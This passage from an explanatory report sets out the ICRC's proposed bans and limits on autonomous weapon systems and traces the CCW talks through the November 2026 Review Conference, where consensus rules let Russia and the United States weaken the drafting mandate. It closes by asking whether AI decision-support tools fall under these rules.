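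The head of US Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approved the strike saw the warnings, or how long that person had to act on them.

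## What new rules does the ICRC want, and how far have states got?

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of AWS and restrict all others, a position it adopted on 12 May 2021 (ICRC 2021). It had been asking states to agree on limits since 2015, but had left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. Zhou was working in the arms unit at the time, but the position paper names no individual authors, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, she wrote.

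### Two bans and a set of limits

One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Existing law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a commander who can't anticipate what will trigger a strike can't direct the weapon at a military objective or limit the harm it does. Lawyers reviewing the weapon would also struggle to anticipate what it will do. After a strike, nobody could explain why the weapon hit a particular person, so it would be hard to hold anyone to account. The ICRC is especially worried about machine learning, above all in systems that change their own targeting parameters during use.

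Since indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, this ban would mainly settle which AWS count as indiscriminate, and much would depend on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes one ordinary lorry in 200 for a rocket launcher. Its engineers can predict how often this will happen but can't explain any single mistake. The treaty text in the ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* would require users to be able to both predict and explain how the weapon will function. A strict reading could rule out much of modern image recognition.

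The ICRC wants the other ban, on AWS that target people, mainly for ethical reasons. It argues that a decision to kill requires someone who deliberates, bears moral responsibility and recognises the dignity of the person who may die. A soldier may also choose not to shoot someone the law allows them to shoot, and handing the decision to a machine removes that possibility.

There is also a legal reason. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. People surrender, collapse and join the fighting in too many ways for a target profile to capture, and their status can change between launch and strike. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of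 violations. This judgement about risk doesn't prove that every use would be unlawful. If such a weapon were used over a trench line that civilians had left months ago, it would mostly endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, and the case for an absolute ban would depend more on ethics.

In its 2024 text, the ICRC defines these weapons partly by whether a person's "presence, proximity or contact" sets them off. This wording comes from the Mine Ban Convention, and Zhou and Raab relied on it in 2019. The definition also covers any weapon with a target profile that represents people.

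The ban would not cover an AWS that targets tanks, although tanks have crews. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to every AWS that endangers people, and considers them most acute when people are the target. But a tank's crew would also die because a sensor matched the tank to a target profile, so the ICRC's ethical argument applies to more weapons than the ban based on it.

For all other AWS, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use them. It also wants a human to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene or switch it off in time. The reasons are mostly legal, and the case of the lorries near the town illustrates them. The 2024 text adds a cap on the number of engagements. If users cannot intervene, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates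 it.

The ICRC based these limits on existing military practice, and in 2021 it knew of no AWS in use against people except mines. The limits therefore looked easy to accept, because states would mostly be promising to carry on as before. But the ICRC also warned that many remote-controlled weapons could already find and track targets, so a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could make them autonomous. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed forces in a few conflict zones had deployed drones able to strike independently, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

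In Wuzhen in November 2025, Staehelin gave a shorter version of the position, calling for the two bans in particular and leaving out the limits on other AWS.

### Why existing law is not enough

The ICRC agrees that IHL already restricts AWS and prohibits some of them. But a treaty could settle some disputes among states over what the existing rules require, and give armies and developers a common standard.

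Existing law may also permit things that the ICRC considers unacceptable. If an army used an AWS against enemy soldiers in a place without civilians, and none of the soldiers were wounded or surrendering, it might break no specific rule. The ICRC points to the Martens clause, a provision in many treaties since 1899, which leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. The clause gives ethics a place in the law, but it is too general to settle on its own whether an army may use a particular weapon.

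The ICRC also fears that, without new rules, state practice will weaken the protection people have now. Armies have good reasons to loosen their present limits, because an AWS can react faster than a human operator, keep attacking when the enemy jams its communications, and operate in swarms too large for people to steer. If enough states start using such weapons over towns for hours at a time, it will become harder to argue that the law forbids this use.

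Supporters of AWS often reply that the weapons may comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison, because people are responsible either way. It instead compares people using weapons against targets they have chosen with people using AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen, and concludes that AWS make existing difficulties worse. The ICRC's comparison fairly describes who decides, but it doesn't show which weapon harms fewer civilians. If jamming has cut the link to a remote-controlled drone, the alternative to an AWS may be an artillery barrage. The ICRC asserts that AWS weaken precision because their users know less about the eventual target, but it gives no casualty figures.

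The CCW has a precedent for acting early. Its fourth protocol banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, as the ICRC notes in its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The comparison works better for weapons that target people than for AWS in general, which the same paper describes as "already a reality".

### Thirteen years of talks

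CCW member states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years and then set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles, but not on whether to write new rules.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to political leaders to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AWS on 22 December. Austria tabled it with 43 co-sponsors, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC's *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024). Their support did not commit them to a treaty. The resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on it. The ICRC's treaty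 text and the American submission of 2024 were responses to that request.

The CCW's members had meanwhile given the GGE its first three-year mandate. It was to report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026 but finish before the end of 2025 if it could, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its task was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", so it could draft treaty-like text without states having agreed to a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reminded delegates of this task when he opened the last session, adding "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

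In den Bosch drafted what he called a rolling text and revised it as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 onwards. The ICRC considered the text a robust basis for a two-tier treaty that would ban the most dangerous AWS and restrict the rest, but it asked states to strengthen the text.

In 2025 the sponsors of a United Nations draft resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations". At their annual meeting that year, which lasted 31 minutes, the members skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

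Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. According to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), they warned that machines might soon select and attack people on their own, which they called "a moral red line". They did not ask for a ban on all AWS, and they called the Review Conference in November the clearest available path to binding rules.

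The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to in den Bosch's later remarks to the conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026, second transcript). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the report heavily watered down. On 22 October, ahead of the conference, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

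### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November 2026. The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, and states will decide only once the drafting is over whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reported. Guterres and Spoljaric had wanted a treaty by 2026, but the conference did not give anyone a mandate to negotiate one.

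The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal that all the others support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this rule changed the GGE's proposed task over the week.

| When | What the proposed text asked for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
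| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Supporters then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. According to Løvold, Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold is a partisan observer, and the meeting was closed. But Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had opposed "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead.

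A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. They may still have had reason to object, because a protocol that most states joined would give other governments a standard for judging Russian and American weapons, and could in time influence customary law.

Under the new mandate, the GGE could still draft a treaty protocol containing both of the ICRC's bans. But states would need another consensus to adopt it, so Russia and the United States would each have another chance to block it.

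### The case for and against a binding treaty

According to the Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny, the United States favoured voluntary norms and would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with IHL. Governments can agree on voluntary norms faster than on a treaty and revise them as the technology changes. Norms that the leading military powers follow may also protect more people than a treaty they refuse to join. The ICRC accepts that political declarations and technical standards can complement binding rules. The disagreement is over whether they can replace those rules, because an army under pressure can drop a voluntary limit just when it would make a difference.

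Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited its own earlier paper, in which it argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that existing law applies, and the ICRC has never disputed this. The argument is weaker as a reason to have no new rules, because delegations at the GGE in September couldn't agree on whether existing law requires a human to make the legal determinations.

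Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Supporters also worried about the slow pace of talks, and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

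The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on this side halfway through the conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls them all supporters, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Jurist's looser wording is safer, because a state that is open to talks may still reject the result. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

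Thöni had put the compromise together with his Peruvian colleague, Elmer Schialer Salcedo. The Swiss foreign ministry defended it as a significant step forward and evidence that progress is possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate and that the main work was still to come, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Two facts support the ministry's view. All the main military powers took part in the agreement, and the GGE is now tasked with working on an instrument rather than just its elements.

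The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules. Campaigners were harsher: Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, where no single government could block them, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on AWS negotiated the same way could include everything the ICRC asked for in 2021, but it would probably not bind some of the states most able to build the weapons.

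### What about software that only advises?

All of these talks are about weapons. The GGE's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, and its draft concerns systems that engage targets without intervention by a human user, so the draft does not cover an AI DSS that leaves the decision to a person. Under the ICRC's 2024 text, too, autonomy in decision support does not by itself make a system an AWS. Staehelin also treated weapons and decision support separately. He asked for human control and judgement to be an overarching principle of international rules on AI, but proposed no specific ban or limit for decision support.

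The ICRC's definition of an AWS could blur this line. It defines an AWS by the absence of human intervention, and it excludes from "human intervention" any input that does not materially affect how the system selects or engages targets. Suppose software picks a target, an operator approves it within seconds without looking at anything else, and the software then fires. The approval arguably changes nothing. If so, the system would count as an AWS, and the rubber stamp Zhou and Greipl describe would not keep it outside the treaty. The ICRC does not draw this conclusion, and negotiators would have to decide how much scrutiny an approval needs to count as human intervention.

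Even this reading would probably not cover the strike on the school in Minab, because the building was on a list of targets prepared in advance. In attacks of that kind, civilians' protection comes from existing IHL and any safeguards an army chooses to adopt for its software.
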